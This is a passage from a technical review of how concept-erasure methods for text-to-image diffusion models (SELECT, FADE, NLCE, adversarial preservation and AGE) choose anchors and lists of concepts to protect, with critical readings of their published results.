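A language model can suggest related concepts for any target in seconds, which helps when there are dozens of targets. The most carefully worked-out version of this idea is SELECT, which Zhang and colleagues published in *Beyond Fixed Anchors* in October 2025 and later revised. SELECT uses one set of suggestions both to choose the anchor and to fill the retain set.

The procedure first prompts a DeepSeek model for sibling exclusive concepts, the kind of anchor described earlier. The prompt rules out synonyms, broader categories, subtypes and minor variants, and gives "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as example answers for "cat". A clean-up step then removes duplicates, anything that contains the target's name, and anything that conflicts with another concept due for erasure.

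The next step tries to predict whether a candidate would make a bad anchor by bringing the target back to mind. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, completes sentences such as "cat often appears with" followed by a blank. For a word $w$ associated with the target, let $W(x,w)$ be the average probability that BERT gives to $w$ when the sentence is about $x$. The score of a candidate anchor $a$ for a target $e$ is

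$$U(a)=\frac{W(a,w)}{W(e,w)}$$

and a low score is good. For the target "car", "train" scored 0.27 and "truck" 1.34, so words that suggest a car suggest a truck even more strongly, and the procedure prefers "train".

Among the low-scoring candidates, SELECT picks as the anchor the one that reads most naturally in the target's place. It measures this by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability. SELECT divides the perplexity of the original prompt by that of the prompt with the candidate substituted, and chooses the candidate with the highest ratio. The search takes about four seconds per target.

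The scoring selects only the anchor, and all the other candidates go into the retain set. For "corgi" the revised version's anchor is "dachshund", and the list is poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug. For "garbage truck" the anchor is "excavator", and the list is front loader, grader, ambulance, taxi and fire truck. Zhang and colleagues argue that siblings are the concepts most at risk because they closely surround the target. This is plausible, but the procedure doesn't estimate how much erasing the target would damage any of them.

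#### How well it works

The first version tested SELECT on ten targets against two fixed anchors, the empty prompt and a general-purpose word. CLIP detected the target in 3.6 per cent of images with SELECT, 32.5 per cent with the empty prompt and 27.1 per cent with the general word. For synonyms of the target, the figures were 25.6, 50.4 and 49.8 per cent, in the same order. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 98.0 per cent with SELECT, 96.3 per cent with the empty prompt and 91.1 per cent with the general word.

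Accuracy on neighbours of the target is the result most relevant to retain sets. The summary gives 95.5 per cent for SELECT, 91.9 for the empty prompt and 88.4 for the general word. The SELECT figure can't be the average of the ten targets, because the individual results in the same version put that average at no more than 93.7, even if SELECT had scored 100 per cent on "cat" and "banana". SELECT's lead over the empty prompt is therefore less than two points, and it comes from one target, "dog", where accuracy on neighbours was 99.4 per cent with SELECT and 72.7 with the empty prompt. Over the other nine targets, SELECT averages at most 93.0 per cent, slightly below both fixed anchors. When it erased "bird", accuracy on neighbours fell to 82.9 per cent, compared with 97.4 for the empty prompt.

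SELECT erased its targets far more thoroughly while keeping neighbours at roughly the same level, which is a decent result overall. But it is better evidence for the anchor than for the list, and the experiment makes their effects hard to separate. In the revised version, the fixed-anchor edits use a different retain set, made of random concepts. For "garbage truck", they protect cat, pig, Pikachu, guitar and watermelon. Even a clear advantage on neighbouring vehicles could therefore come from the anchor, the list, or both.

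Zhang and colleagues test the effect of the list on its own in one comparison. They erase "banana" with and without the retained sibling concepts, and the pictures of apples, coconuts, mangoes and pineapples look better with them. However, the images were selected, and apple and pineapple are both on the revised version's retain list for "banana". If the first version used a similar list, half of the test concepts were explicitly protected.

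For large-scale erasure of celebrities and artists, the revised version replaces sibling lists with the fixed lists of 100 names, because one target's sibling is often another target. SELECT and the fixed anchors use the same lists. With MACE as the editing method, a face detector recognised the retained celebrities in 76.9 per cent of images with SELECT's anchors and 79.0 per cent with the anchor "a person". The people tested are the same 100 on the list, so the figures don't measure the effect on any other celebrity.

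For nudity, too, better erasure came with worse preservation. With SPEED, SELECT's anchors reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on a standard set of prompts to 15, compared with 75 for the anchor "a person wearing clothes". But FID on COCO captions worsened from 25.77 to 31.55.

#### How the suggestions go wrong

None of SELECT's filters uses the image generator. One language model suggests names and others score them, so a name can pass every check even if Stable Diffusion can't produce the person's likeness. For example, SELECT's anchor for Stan Lee is Jim Shooter, a sensible choice given comic book history, but Shooter was an editor whose face may barely appear in the training data. The same table lists Lupita Nyong'o as the anchor for more than a dozen celebrities, which suggests that the language model tends to repeat certain names. When a retain list includes a name the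 generator can't depict accurately, the edit protects whatever vague image the generator associates with that name. Generating a few images of each suggestion with the unedited model would reveal such names and take little computation.

A synonym on the list does more harm than a useless name, because it works against the erasure. SELECT rejects candidates that contain the target's own words, but "refuse lorry" shares none with "garbage truck", so only the instruction in the prompt keeps it out. The toy model from the first section illustrates the damage, using the same settings ($\alpha=\beta=1$, $\lambda=0.5$) and a synonym whose embedding has a dot product of 0.95 with the target's. With no retain set, the edit moves the target 67 per cent of the way to the anchor. With the synonym as the only retained concept, it moves the target 44 per cent of the way and the synonym 35 per cent. An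 ordinary neighbour, with a dot product of 0.6, would reduce the target's movement only to 60 per cent. A stricter method that forbids any change to retained concepts would weaken the erasure more.

The remaining failure is harder to catch, since every item on the list looks right. The list contains only concepts that the language model treats as related, and the prompt narrows it further. The ban on broader categories keeps "dog" off any list for "corgi", although erasing "corgi" could easily damage "dog" too. For "nudity", the suggestions are clothed people such as "a firefighter in full gear" and "a scuba diver in a full wetsuit", while the concepts known to be damaged are "women", "men" and "person". Firefighters and divers may share enough with "women" to protect it, but the procedure has no step to test this.

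### Six lists for one garbage truck

Suppose a developer wants to erase "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and drafts one list of each kind without looking at the results of the earlier damage tests. In those tests, this erasure damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" in particular, and every erasure in the NetFive map damaged "oboe" and "bell cote". The SELECT row uses its published list, and the other rows are illustrative drafts.

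| List | Boat | Car | Bus | Oboe | Bell cote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt and "a photo" | No | No | No | No | No |
| 1,000 random COCO captions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Hand-written: car, bus, van, fire engine, tractor | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ImageNet classes, related ones removed | Probably | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random distant points | No | No | No | No | No |
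| SELECT: front loader, grader, ambulance, taxi, fire truck | No | No | No | No | No |

The most sophisticated list includes none of the five by name, while a random sample of captions should include three. This is partly luck, because people often photograph the damaged vehicles, and the captions would do much worse for a target such as Snoopy. The comparison is also a little unfair to SELECT, because protecting a taxi presumably protects other cars to some extent, whereas a caption about a bus at a kerb protects only that sentence. Bui and colleagues didn't choose their test concepts to cover all vehicles, so the front loader may also be damaged without anyone having measured it.

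The filtered class names and the sibling list have nearly opposite gaps. Filtering out everything related to garbage trucks leaves the bus unprotected but still protects the oboe, which the model learned only weakly. A request for siblings of the garbage truck produces only concepts close to it, so the list would never include the oboe. A developer could combine the two lists, and add the captions as well, since all three take almost no effort to make. But every protected concept that overlaps with the garbage truck also makes the truck harder to erase.

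## Listing the target's semantic neighbours

Instead of asking a language model, a developer can measure which concepts look like the target in the generator's own images, as Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, do. Their method, FADE, draws up the retain set in four steps:

1. Take a pool of classes, such as the 120 breeds in the Stanford Dogs dataset, and generate images of every class with the unedited model.
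2. Pass the images through CLIP's image encoder and average the results, so that each class has a single vector.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the target's vector and each of the others.
4. Keep the five classes with the highest similarity.

For "Welsh springer spaniel", the five are the Brittany spaniel, English springer, English setter, cocker spaniel and Sussex spaniel. The class vectors don't depend on the target, so the developer has to generate the images only once per model.

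FADE, with ImageNet as the pool, lists tow truck, trailer truck, moving van, snowplow and ambulance as neighbours of "garbage truck". In the comparison of six lists above, this list would do no better than SELECT's, since it contains none of "boat", "car", "bus", "oboe" and "bell cote". FADE couldn't have chosen "boat" or "car", because ImageNet has no classes with those names, only more specific ones such as lifeboat and sports car.

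Thakral and colleagues support the selection step with a theorem. According to the theorem, a classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours in feature space approaches an ideal classifier as the number of examples and the number of neighbours both grow without limit. This gives some reason to think that CLIP features separate classes well. However, the theorem does not address which classes an erasure damages, and it requires the number of neighbours to grow, while FADE always uses five.

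### What the three losses do

FADE leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of matrices that are added to them. Training takes 500 steps and minimises a weighted sum of three losses. In the notation used earlier, with $e$ for the target and $R$ for the five neighbours, the erasing loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(e)\|^2+\delta\Big)$$

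The first distance is between the edited model's prediction for "Welsh springer spaniel" and the original model's predictions for the neighbours. The second is between the edited and original predictions for the spaniel. The loss falls to zero once the edited prediction is closer to the neighbours' predictions than to the original spaniel prediction by a margin $\delta$, which Thakral and colleagues set to 1. The neighbours therefore serve partly as anchors, because training moves the edited prediction towards them.

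The guidance loss, $\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\|^2$, pulls the target towards a neutral "null" concept, so the developer doesn't need to choose an anchor for each target. The adjacency loss is the usual preservation term, averaged over the five neighbours. The default weights are 3 for erasing, 50 for guidance and 1,000 for adjacency.

Thakral and colleagues also trained FADE on the Welsh springer spaniel with some of the losses missing:

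| Losses used | Target erased | Average accuracy on the five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.6% | 92.6% |
| No adjacency loss | 25.4% | 80.2% |
| No erasing loss | 28.0% | 95.1% |
| No guidance loss | 100.0% | 76.1% |

Removing the adjacency loss lowers accuracy on the neighbours by 12 points, as expected. It also lowers erasure by 74 points, which is strange because removing a restriction on the edit should make erasure easier. Thakral and colleagues don't explain this. Because the two models differ so much in how far they erased the target, the 12-point drop doesn't isolate the list's contribution.

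### Accuracy on the listed neighbours

Thakral and colleagues tested FADE on three dogs, three flowers and three birds, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and classifiers fine-tuned on its images. The table gives the results for the Welsh springer spaniel. SPM is the add-on method described in the previous section.

| Class | Similarity to target | Original model | FADE | SPM | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
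| Welsh springer spaniel (target) | – | 99.1% | 0.5% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Brittany spaniel | 98.2% | 95.4% | 81.9% | 54.6% | 0% |
| English springer | 97.1% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 24.4% | 0% |
| English setter | 95.1% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 73.9% | 0% |
| Cocker spaniel | 95.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 84.1% | 40.0% |
| Sussex spaniel | 93.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 88.8% | 60.6% |

Four of the five breeds are almost unharmed by FADE, and the fifth loses about 14 points. Over the nine targets, FADE's average accuracy on the neighbours ranges from 90 to 97 per cent, compared with 62 to 95 for SPM, 32 to 61 for UCE, 4 to 48 for ESD and at most 6 for Receler. (Nearly all of ESD's scores on individual classes are multiples of ten, so they probably rest on very few images.)

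The differences are large, but the test strongly favours FADE because it uses the same five breeds that FADE's adjacency loss protects. ESD has no retain set, and Thakral and colleagues put only the parent category, "dog", in UCE's for all the breeds. A fairer comparison would give UCE the five neighbours too. The experiment shows that a method with these breeds on its list preserves them better than methods without them, but not that the five nearest breeds are a better choice than some other five.

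FADE scored lower when *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) repeated the German shepherd test with the same five neighbours. It averaged 75.3 per cent, against 95.5 in the original study, while the paper's own method averaged 77.8. The experiment used a model distilled to generate images in a few steps, so part of FADE's drop may come from the model being weaker before erasure.

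One figure in the FADE study's supplement looks like a misprint. The original model's accuracy on the bank swallow, a neighbour of the barn swallow, is listed as 9.79 per cent, rising to 93.60 per cent after FADE erases the barn swallow. The erasure is very unlikely to have taught the model to draw bank swallows, and every other listed neighbour starts above 85 per cent, so the original figure probably lost a digit rather than reflecting a weakly learned concept.

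#### Where other methods begin to fail

Thakral and colleagues also plotted accuracy on neighbouring classes against their CLIP similarity to the target, leaving out methods that erased too little. ESD and Forget-Me-Not begin to lose accuracy at about 78 per cent similarity. Forget-Me-Not works by weakening the model's attention to the target. Receler fails at 80 per cent and SPM above 90 per cent, while FADE stays accurate at the highest levels tested.

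The ten classes nearest to each of the nine targets all have similarity scores of at least 88 per cent, which puts them above the thresholds for ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Receler. The thresholds were also calculated with one encoder and one way of averaging images, so a developer who measures similarity differently can't reuse them.

How strongly a method erases the target also affects the neighbours. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), "dog" was the most entangled concept tested. STEREO, which is designed to withstand attempts to recover the target, erased "dog" completely but scored only 1.8 out of 100 for preserving its neighbours. ESD scored 93.5 for preserving neighbours but only 75 for erasure. In Thakral and colleagues' tests, ESD erased its targets completely but preserved their neighbours poorly, so its failure at 78 per cent similarity is presumably not a fixed property of the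 method.

#### The human study

Forty participants judged whether the target was gone from images made by the edited models, and whether its three nearest neighbours had survived.

| Method | Target judged erased | Neighbours judged retained |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 86.7% | 0.03% |
| ESD | 73.3% | 37.2% |
| FADE | 51.9% | 69.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| SPM | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 53.1% |

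FADE has the best combined score, 59.5, which is the harmonic mean of the two columns. (The study's main text swaps the combined scores of ESD and Concept Ablation. The supplement's figures, 49.4 and 38.4, match the columns.) But people judged FADE's erasure successful only about half the time, less often than ESD's or Receler's, although by the classifier's measure its success rate was at least 99.6 per cent for every target.

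The erasing loss may account for some of this gap. It pushes the target towards its nearest neighbours, so a prompt for a Welsh springer spaniel could yield something like a Brittany spaniel. That image would count as a success under a breed classifier, but someone who had just seen a few example photographs might still see a Welsh springer. The participants may also have found the task hard, and the study gives no scores for the unedited model's images to check this against. The gap hardly matters for a dog breed, but a company removing a cartoon character to avoid a copyright claim would care more about whether people recognise the character than whether a classifier does.

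### Text, images and taxonomy

Comparing text embeddings to find neighbours takes much less computation and requires no images. In a 2024 study, Bui and colleagues ranked the 3,000 most common English words by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to each target's, and published the lists. They used the lists to narrow a later search for damaged concepts, and didn't protect every word on them.

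The fifty words nearest to "garbage truck" begin with related words ("truck", "vehicle", "waste", "pollution" and "bus"), but the next is "terrible", and "vegetable", "divorce", "opinion", "yeah" and "stupid" appear further down. The list omits "car" and "boat", which this erasure damaged, and "road", which was worth protecting, though all three are common words. The list for "nudity" includes "nut", apparently because of its spelling, but not "women", "men" or "person". The list for the artist Kelly McKernan includes "flesh", "income" and "sister", because a vocabulary of common words contains no other painters.

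Some words appear on the lists for unrelated targets. "Comprehensive" is on the lists for garbage truck, cassette player and French horn, and Bui and colleagues found "another" near garbage truck, church, French horn and nudity. Such words seem to be close to almost everything in CLIP's text space. A developer could probably remove many of them by subtracting each word's average similarity to a wide range of other concepts from its similarity to the target. The developer would also have to remove the target itself, because "church" comes first on the list for "church".

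Still, text similarity is useful for predicting how far a closed-form edit shifts each concept, because the shift depends on the concept's overlap with the target. If "yeah" is closer to "garbage truck" than "car" is, UCE may well change the output for "yeah" more. But few people ask for a picture of "yeah", and the model has no consistent image of it for the edit to damage. A ranking by text similarity can therefore predict the size of each shift correctly but be a poor guide to which pictures get worse. *CRCE* adds that cosine similarity in CLIP's space often differs from human judgments of which concepts are alike.

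Image features avoid most of these absurdities. An image of "divorce" is unlikely to resemble one of a garbage truck, and the images also reflect what the particular generator draws. But FADE's results suggest that images leave something out. The table shows what happened to the blue jay's five nearest neighbours when Thakral and colleagues erased "blue jay" with Concept Ablation, using "bird" as the anchor.

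| Neighbour | Image similarity | Original model | After Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida jay | 93.6% | 98.6% | 46.3% |
| White-breasted nuthatch | 92.5% | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| Green jay | 91.9% | 99.9% | 52.0% |
| Cardinal | 90.9% | 100.0% | 86.9% |
| Blue-winged warbler | 90.0% | 93.0% | 49.3% |

The birds that share a word with the target, either "jay" or "blue", lost 44 to 52 points. The nuthatch lost 27 and the cardinal 13. Of the five birds, the blue-winged warbler has images least similar to the target's, yet it lost more than three times as much as the cardinal. This makes sense because the edit changes the weights that process the word "blue" in every prompt.

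The evidence from erasing the barn swallow is mixed. With SPM, accuracy fell by 46 points on the cliff swallow but by only 11 on the lazuli bunting, which ranks higher by image similarity. With Concept Ablation, accuracy on the two fell by about the same amount. Shared words also can't be the whole explanation, because Saha and colleagues found that erasing "cup" reduced accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90 per cent to below 50 with every method they tried.

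Some of the damaged images also suggest that the words in a concept's name matter. After some erasures with ESD and Receler, prompts for the cliff swallow and the tree swallow produced cliffs or trees, as if only the first word still had an effect. After the blanket flower was erased, the prompt "Sweet William flower" produced a man, apparently because of the name "William".

A taxonomy, which groups concepts into categories, would have put the tree swallow next to the barn swallow. FADE ranks it seventh, behind two buntings, a warbler and a grosbeak, so it misses the list of five. For ImageNet, however, Thakral and colleagues report that their image-based neighbours closely match groups that other researchers compiled by hand. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), which studies classifiers rather than image generators, reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, whose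 hundred classes are sorted into broader categories. Neighbours found by an automatic search worked about as well as those taken from the categories.

Where a good taxonomy exists, a developer can often use it instead of generating images. But many targets have no taxonomy or fit poorly into the one available. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) presents a method that erases related concepts together under a shared parent category, and notes that it may work less well when concepts share few parents. A taxonomy of animals also doesn't cover the sun and the moon, or other things that are linked only because people mention them together.

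Each measure misses some damage, so it makes sense to combine them. When erasing "blue jay", a developer could list the classes whose images are most similar to the target's, then add every class in the pool whose name shares a word with the target.

### Searching Wikipedia for neighbours

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses both text and images, and a much larger pool of candidates. Its method, NLCE, starts from Wikipedia titles and keeps those whose text embeddings are closest to the target's. It then removes abstract terms, using a model that scores words for concreteness, and obscure terms, using Wikipedia page views. Finally, it generates ten images of each remaining candidate and ranks the candidates by CLIP image similarity, much as FADE does.

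The concreteness filter should remove "divorce" and "yeah", but the lists still contain odd entries. The ten neighbours of alpine sea holly, a flower, include the *Flor de la Mar*, a Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, a hill in Kansas. They may have passed the image check because Stable Diffusion draws flowers when a prompt contains "flor" or "sunflower". The neighbours of the bluetick, a hunting dog, include the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound.

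The search failed completely for "Chow", the dog breed. It returned names that only look or sound similar, such as Shou Zi Chew, Wendy Choo and the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's, and NLCE then failed to erase the breed. When Shi and colleagues searched for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead, they got the Pomeranian, the Welsh corgi and other dogs. Anyone reading the list before the edit would have quickly spotted the mistake.

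NLCE protects the neighbours without any training, by changing how the cross-attention layers process text. Let $P_F$ be the operation that keeps only the part of an embedding lying in the target's directions, and $P_N$ the same for the neighbours. Ignoring some extra weights inside each, NLCE applies

$$P=(I-\beta P_F)+\gamma P_N P_F$$

The bracket removes the target's component from every embedding, with strength $\beta$. The last term restores what the target shares with its neighbours, with strength $\gamma$, so that erasing one retriever breed doesn't remove what all retrievers have in common. With both strengths at 1, a target lying entirely within the neighbours' directions would be fully restored. A synonym on the list is therefore as harmful here as it was for UCE. Two later stages find the parts of the image where the target persists and wipe them.

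Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on all the other flowers or dogs in the test, so the figures cover many classes that are not on the neighbour lists:

| Target | Target still recognised | Other classes retained | Best retention by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 0% | 82.1% | 81.6% (SLD) |
| Camellia | 12% | 84.2% | 78.6% (GLoCE) |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 16% | 79.1% | 74.5% (GLoCE) |
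| Bluetick | 0% | 75.9% | 73.6% (GLoCE) |

GLoCE, which edits only the region of the image where the target appears, left the target recognisable in 28 to 92 per cent of images for these three, so NLCE is clearly better. SLD comes closer to NLCE on sea holly. It steers generation away from the target without a list of neighbours, yet it erased the flower completely and kept almost as many of the other flowers as NLCE did.

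When Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds at once, NLCE kept 91.9 per cent accuracy on the other breeds, compared with less than 80 per cent after erasing just one. This is probably because, with several targets, NLCE applies an edit only when it detects the corresponding target in the prompt, so a request for another breed mostly runs on the unedited model. Raising $\gamma$, the strength of the neighbour term, from 0.8 to 1.2 left accuracy at 91.9 per cent, so the neighbours seem to contribute little to the ten-breed result.

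### Targets without a class list

Every neighbour in FADE's published lists comes from a dataset already divided into classes, so the choice of dataset largely determines which neighbours appear. The German shepherd's fifth neighbour is the golden retriever. A wolf looks more like a German shepherd than a golden retriever does, but Stanford Dogs has no class for wolves or for dogs in general, so FADE can't list either.

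When the target is a person, Wikipedia can supply the missing pool. For Elon Musk, NLCE finds Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Tim Cook and other executives. For Anna Kendrick, it finds Emma Kenney, Emily Kinney and Kyla Kenedy, which again suggests that spelling plays a part. After NLCE erased each of three celebrities, the other person in a two-person picture stayed recognisable in 93 to 97 per cent of images, about the same as with GLoCE. But Shi and colleagues chose the second person at random, so the test doesn't show whether Bezos in particular stays recognisable after NLCE erases Musk.

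Neighbours are harder to list for an artist's style. Shi and colleagues leave style out of one analysis because, in their view, it lacks a neighbour structure, and they publish no neighbours for the two artists they erase. That may be too pessimistic, since Degas is surely closer to Monet than Warhol is. A developer could generate the same scenes in the style of each of the thousand artists whose names Gandikota and colleagues used, then compare the images' CLIP features. Those features also record what a picture shows, so if the scenes differed, two artists could count as neighbours just because both pictures showed harbours. Nobody seems to have tested whether this method would identify the styles that an erasure damages.

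When the target is nudity, its closest neighbours are often concepts that should be erased too. "Naked" and "breast" come near the top of the text list, and they would presumably rank high by image as well. A rule that protects the five closest concepts would then protect part of the target. Similarity scores don't show where the target ends, so the developer has to decide that before choosing which neighbours to protect. FADE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on a standard set of prompts by 88 per cent, but Thakral and colleagues don't name the neighbours they protected in that experiment or report what happened to "women" and "person".

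## Searching automatically for the most vulnerable concepts

Similarity to the target is a proxy for damage. A method can instead look for damage directly while it edits the model, and protect whichever concept has changed most so far. Bui and colleagues call this adversarial preservation and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. In the same study, they found that erasing "garbage truck" damages boats, cars and buses.

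### How adversarial preservation works

The method fine-tunes the model in the usual way, with one frozen copy and one in training, but it has no fixed retain set. The developer supplies a candidate pool instead. Each training step has two parts:

1. Find the word in the pool for which the two copies' noise predictions differ most.
2. Update the weights so that the prediction for the target moves towards the one for a neutral prompt, and the prediction for the chosen word moves back towards its original.

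The next step searches again. If the edit has so far changed "bus" more than any other word, the update repairs "bus". If "truck" is then the worst affected, the next update repairs "truck". With $C$ for the candidate pool and $\varnothing$ for the neutral prompt, the objective for one target is

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{r\in C}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\|^2+\beta\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\|^2$$

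The maximum is over the word $r$ and the minimum is over the weights. Only the second distance depends on $r$, so the search is just for the word with the largest change. Bui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.

The maximum is an upper limit on the change to every word in the pool, since no word changes more than the most affected one. A sum over a fixed list can stay small even if one concept changes a lot, as long as the others change little. However, the limit holds only if the search finds the most affected word. The objective also measures changes in predicted noise, which need not match the loss of quality that a person would notice.

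### Why a free search fails

Checking every word at every step would be very slow, because each check requires running the image network. A faster search treats the embedding as a point that can move anywhere in its space. It starts at the target's own embedding and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the change in the model's output. This method, called projected gradient descent, is a standard way to find inputs that fool a classifier.

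When Bui and colleagues tried this with "garbage truck", the embedding soon stopped producing any recognisable object and gave only a background with some of the truck's colour. Their project page attributes this to words being isolated points in a continuous space, which makes a step along the gradient unlikely to land on one. The edit then protects a point that no user's prompt would reach. The search also starts in a bad place, because the points around it are so close to the target that protecting them works against the erasure.

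The solution is to search over weights on words. Each word $i$ in the pool has a weight $\pi_i$, and the method combines the words' embeddings $r_i$ using a formula called the Gumbel-Softmax:

$$s_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/T\big)},\qquad r=\sum_i s_i\,r_i$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, one $s_i$ is usually close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so $r$ is nearly the embedding of a real word. But the formula is smooth, so the method can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the damage and raise the weights of the words that increase it. The noise gives other words a chance of being selected.

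### The shortlist behind the search

The Gumbel-Softmax needs the embedding of every word in the pool, so a large pool takes a lot of computing resources. Bui and colleagues therefore rank 3,000 common English words by text similarity to the target and use only the nearest 50 for "nudity" and the nearest 100 for other targets. The search takes two steps before each of the 1,000 weight updates. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a run takes less than an hour for most targets and less than six hours for nudity, which requires changing more of the network.

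The automatic search begins with the similarity shortlist that puts "yeah" near "garbage truck". The shortlist for "nudity" omits "women", "men" and "person", so the search can't select them for protection, however badly the edit damages them.

The same study gives good reason to distrust the shortlist. Bui and colleagues compared several concepts' text similarity to "nudity" with how much erasing "nudity" damaged them. Apart from "naked", the empty prompt was the most similar, yet it suffered the least damage of all. "A photo" and "president" were both close to "nudity", but the erasure affected them differently. The researchers present this as an argument for searching instead of relying on similarity, but it also applies to the way they narrow the pool.

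### Results on five erased classes

The main test erases five Imagenette classes at once and checks whether the other five survive. Each figure is an average over four different choices of the five classes:

| Method | Erased classes absent from top five guesses | Other classes in top five guesses | Other classes as top guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 78.0% |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% | 55.2% |
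| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 23.4% |

Adversarial preservation erases about as well as Concept Ablation and scores 13 points higher on the other classes by the top-five measure, though still almost 18 points below the original model. It could not have protected most of the classes it preserved by name, since "golf ball" and "chain saw" are unlikely to be on a list of common English words. But the table compares whole methods, which differ in more than their choice of concepts to protect. The earlier comparison with fixed choices such as "road" is more direct evidence that the search helps, though it covers only a few targets.

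On nudity, a detector at its most lenient setting found exposed body parts in 3.6 per cent of the method's images, compared with 5.3 per cent for ESD, 6.9 for UCE and 16.7 for the original model. The researchers also report the best FID against real photographs, 15.5, but this is weak evidence of preservation because the unedited model scored worse, at 16.1, in their later study.

The results for artists are less favourable. Adversarial preservation erased the chosen artists more completely than UCE, with an average CLIP score of 21.6 against 24.5, but it preserved the other artists slightly less well, with a score of 30.1 against 30.9. The search could not select another artist directly, because a pool of common English words contains no painters' names.

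### Searching harder made it worse

Bui and colleagues also varied the size of the pool, the vocabulary and the number of search steps:

| Candidate pool | Search steps | Targets erased (top five) | Others preserved (top five) | Others preserved (top guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 common words | 2 | 92.8% | 80.9% | 63.3% |
| 50 common words | 2 | 91.5% | 81.4% | 63.3% |
| 100 common words | 2 | 95.6% | 83.0% | 63.8% |
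| 100 common words | 4 | 95.8% | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| 100 common words | 8 | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.1% |
| CLIP tokens | 2 | 94.8% | 87.2% | 69.2% |

A pool five times as large improves preservation by only two points. Switching the vocabulary from common words to CLIP's tokens, with the nonsensical ones filtered out, helps more, raising top-guess preservation from 63.8 to 69.2 per cent while weakening erasure by less than a point. The study gives no margins of error for these runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

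With eight search steps, top-five preservation fell by 12 points, a large drop that Bui and colleagues report but don't explain. If the method works because it finds the most damaged word, searching longer should improve preservation, or at least not reduce it.

The search also finds puzzling words. When the researchers erased "garbage truck" along with four other classes, the protected word changed from "truck" to "title", then "morning", then "great". The images produced from these words changed smoothly during training, so the researchers think the search is finding a vulnerable kind of picture and the word attached to it matters less.

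The search may be protecting a more or less random word from the shortlist at each step. It adjusts its weights in very small increments, and if they remain nearly equal, random noise determines which word is chosen. Protecting a constantly changing selection of words might still be useful, but it would not require a search. A control that chose a word at random from the same hundred at each step could show whether preservation gets worse without the search, but the published ablations don't include one.

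A developer can't use the search to draw up a retain set for another method, and a list that ends in "great" doesn't help them decide which pictures to check.

### Using the protected concept as the anchor

In their NetFive study, Bui and colleagues changed the method so that the concept found by the search is also the anchor. They call the new version Adaptive Guided Erasure, or AGE. Its objective is

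$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{r\in C}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\|^2+\beta\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\|^2$$

Now both distances depend on $r$. The first favours words whose pictures differ from the edited model's pictures for the target, which should keep the search away from synonyms of the target. The second still favours words that the edit has damaged. AGE also carries its weights over from one step to the next, and it can choose a blend of several words.

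On the same Imagenette test, AGE preserved 95.6 per cent of the other classes by the top-five measure, only two points below the original model. Its erasure score of 95.7 per cent was almost the same as before. Preservation improved greatly, but the pool of concepts it searches had also changed. For objects, AGE searches the thousand ImageNet classes, again narrowed to the hundred most similar to the target. Those thousand include the test classes, so the search may sometimes protect the same classes that the test measures.

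Another experiment shows how much AGE depends on the pool:

| AGE's candidate pool | Targets erased (top five) | Others preserved (top five) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| Common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| CLIP tokens | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT's suggestions | 41.8% | 96.5% |

For the last row, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 100 other objects that resemble the target. This pool gave the best preservation but very poor erasure. For "church", the search chose "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". ResNet-50 listed "church" among its top five guesses for every chapel image the researchers generated with the original model, so an edit that turns churches into chapels while protecting chapels barely erases churches.

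AGE's safeguard against synonyms doesn't work when nearly everything in the pool is a synonym. It probably also weakens during training. At the start, the model still draws a church for "church", so "chapel" scores low on the first distance. Once the edited model draws something else for "church", a chapel is far from that image too, so "chapel" no longer scores low. A synonym also scores high on the second distance, because an edit that changes "church" will change "chapel" almost as much.

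The original version has no safeguard. Its shortlist for "nudity" includes "naked", "breast" and "sexual", and "naked" was among the concepts most damaged by erasing nudity, so a perfect search would restore it immediately. The low rate of exposed body parts suggests that this didn't happen often, but perhaps only because the search is imperfect.

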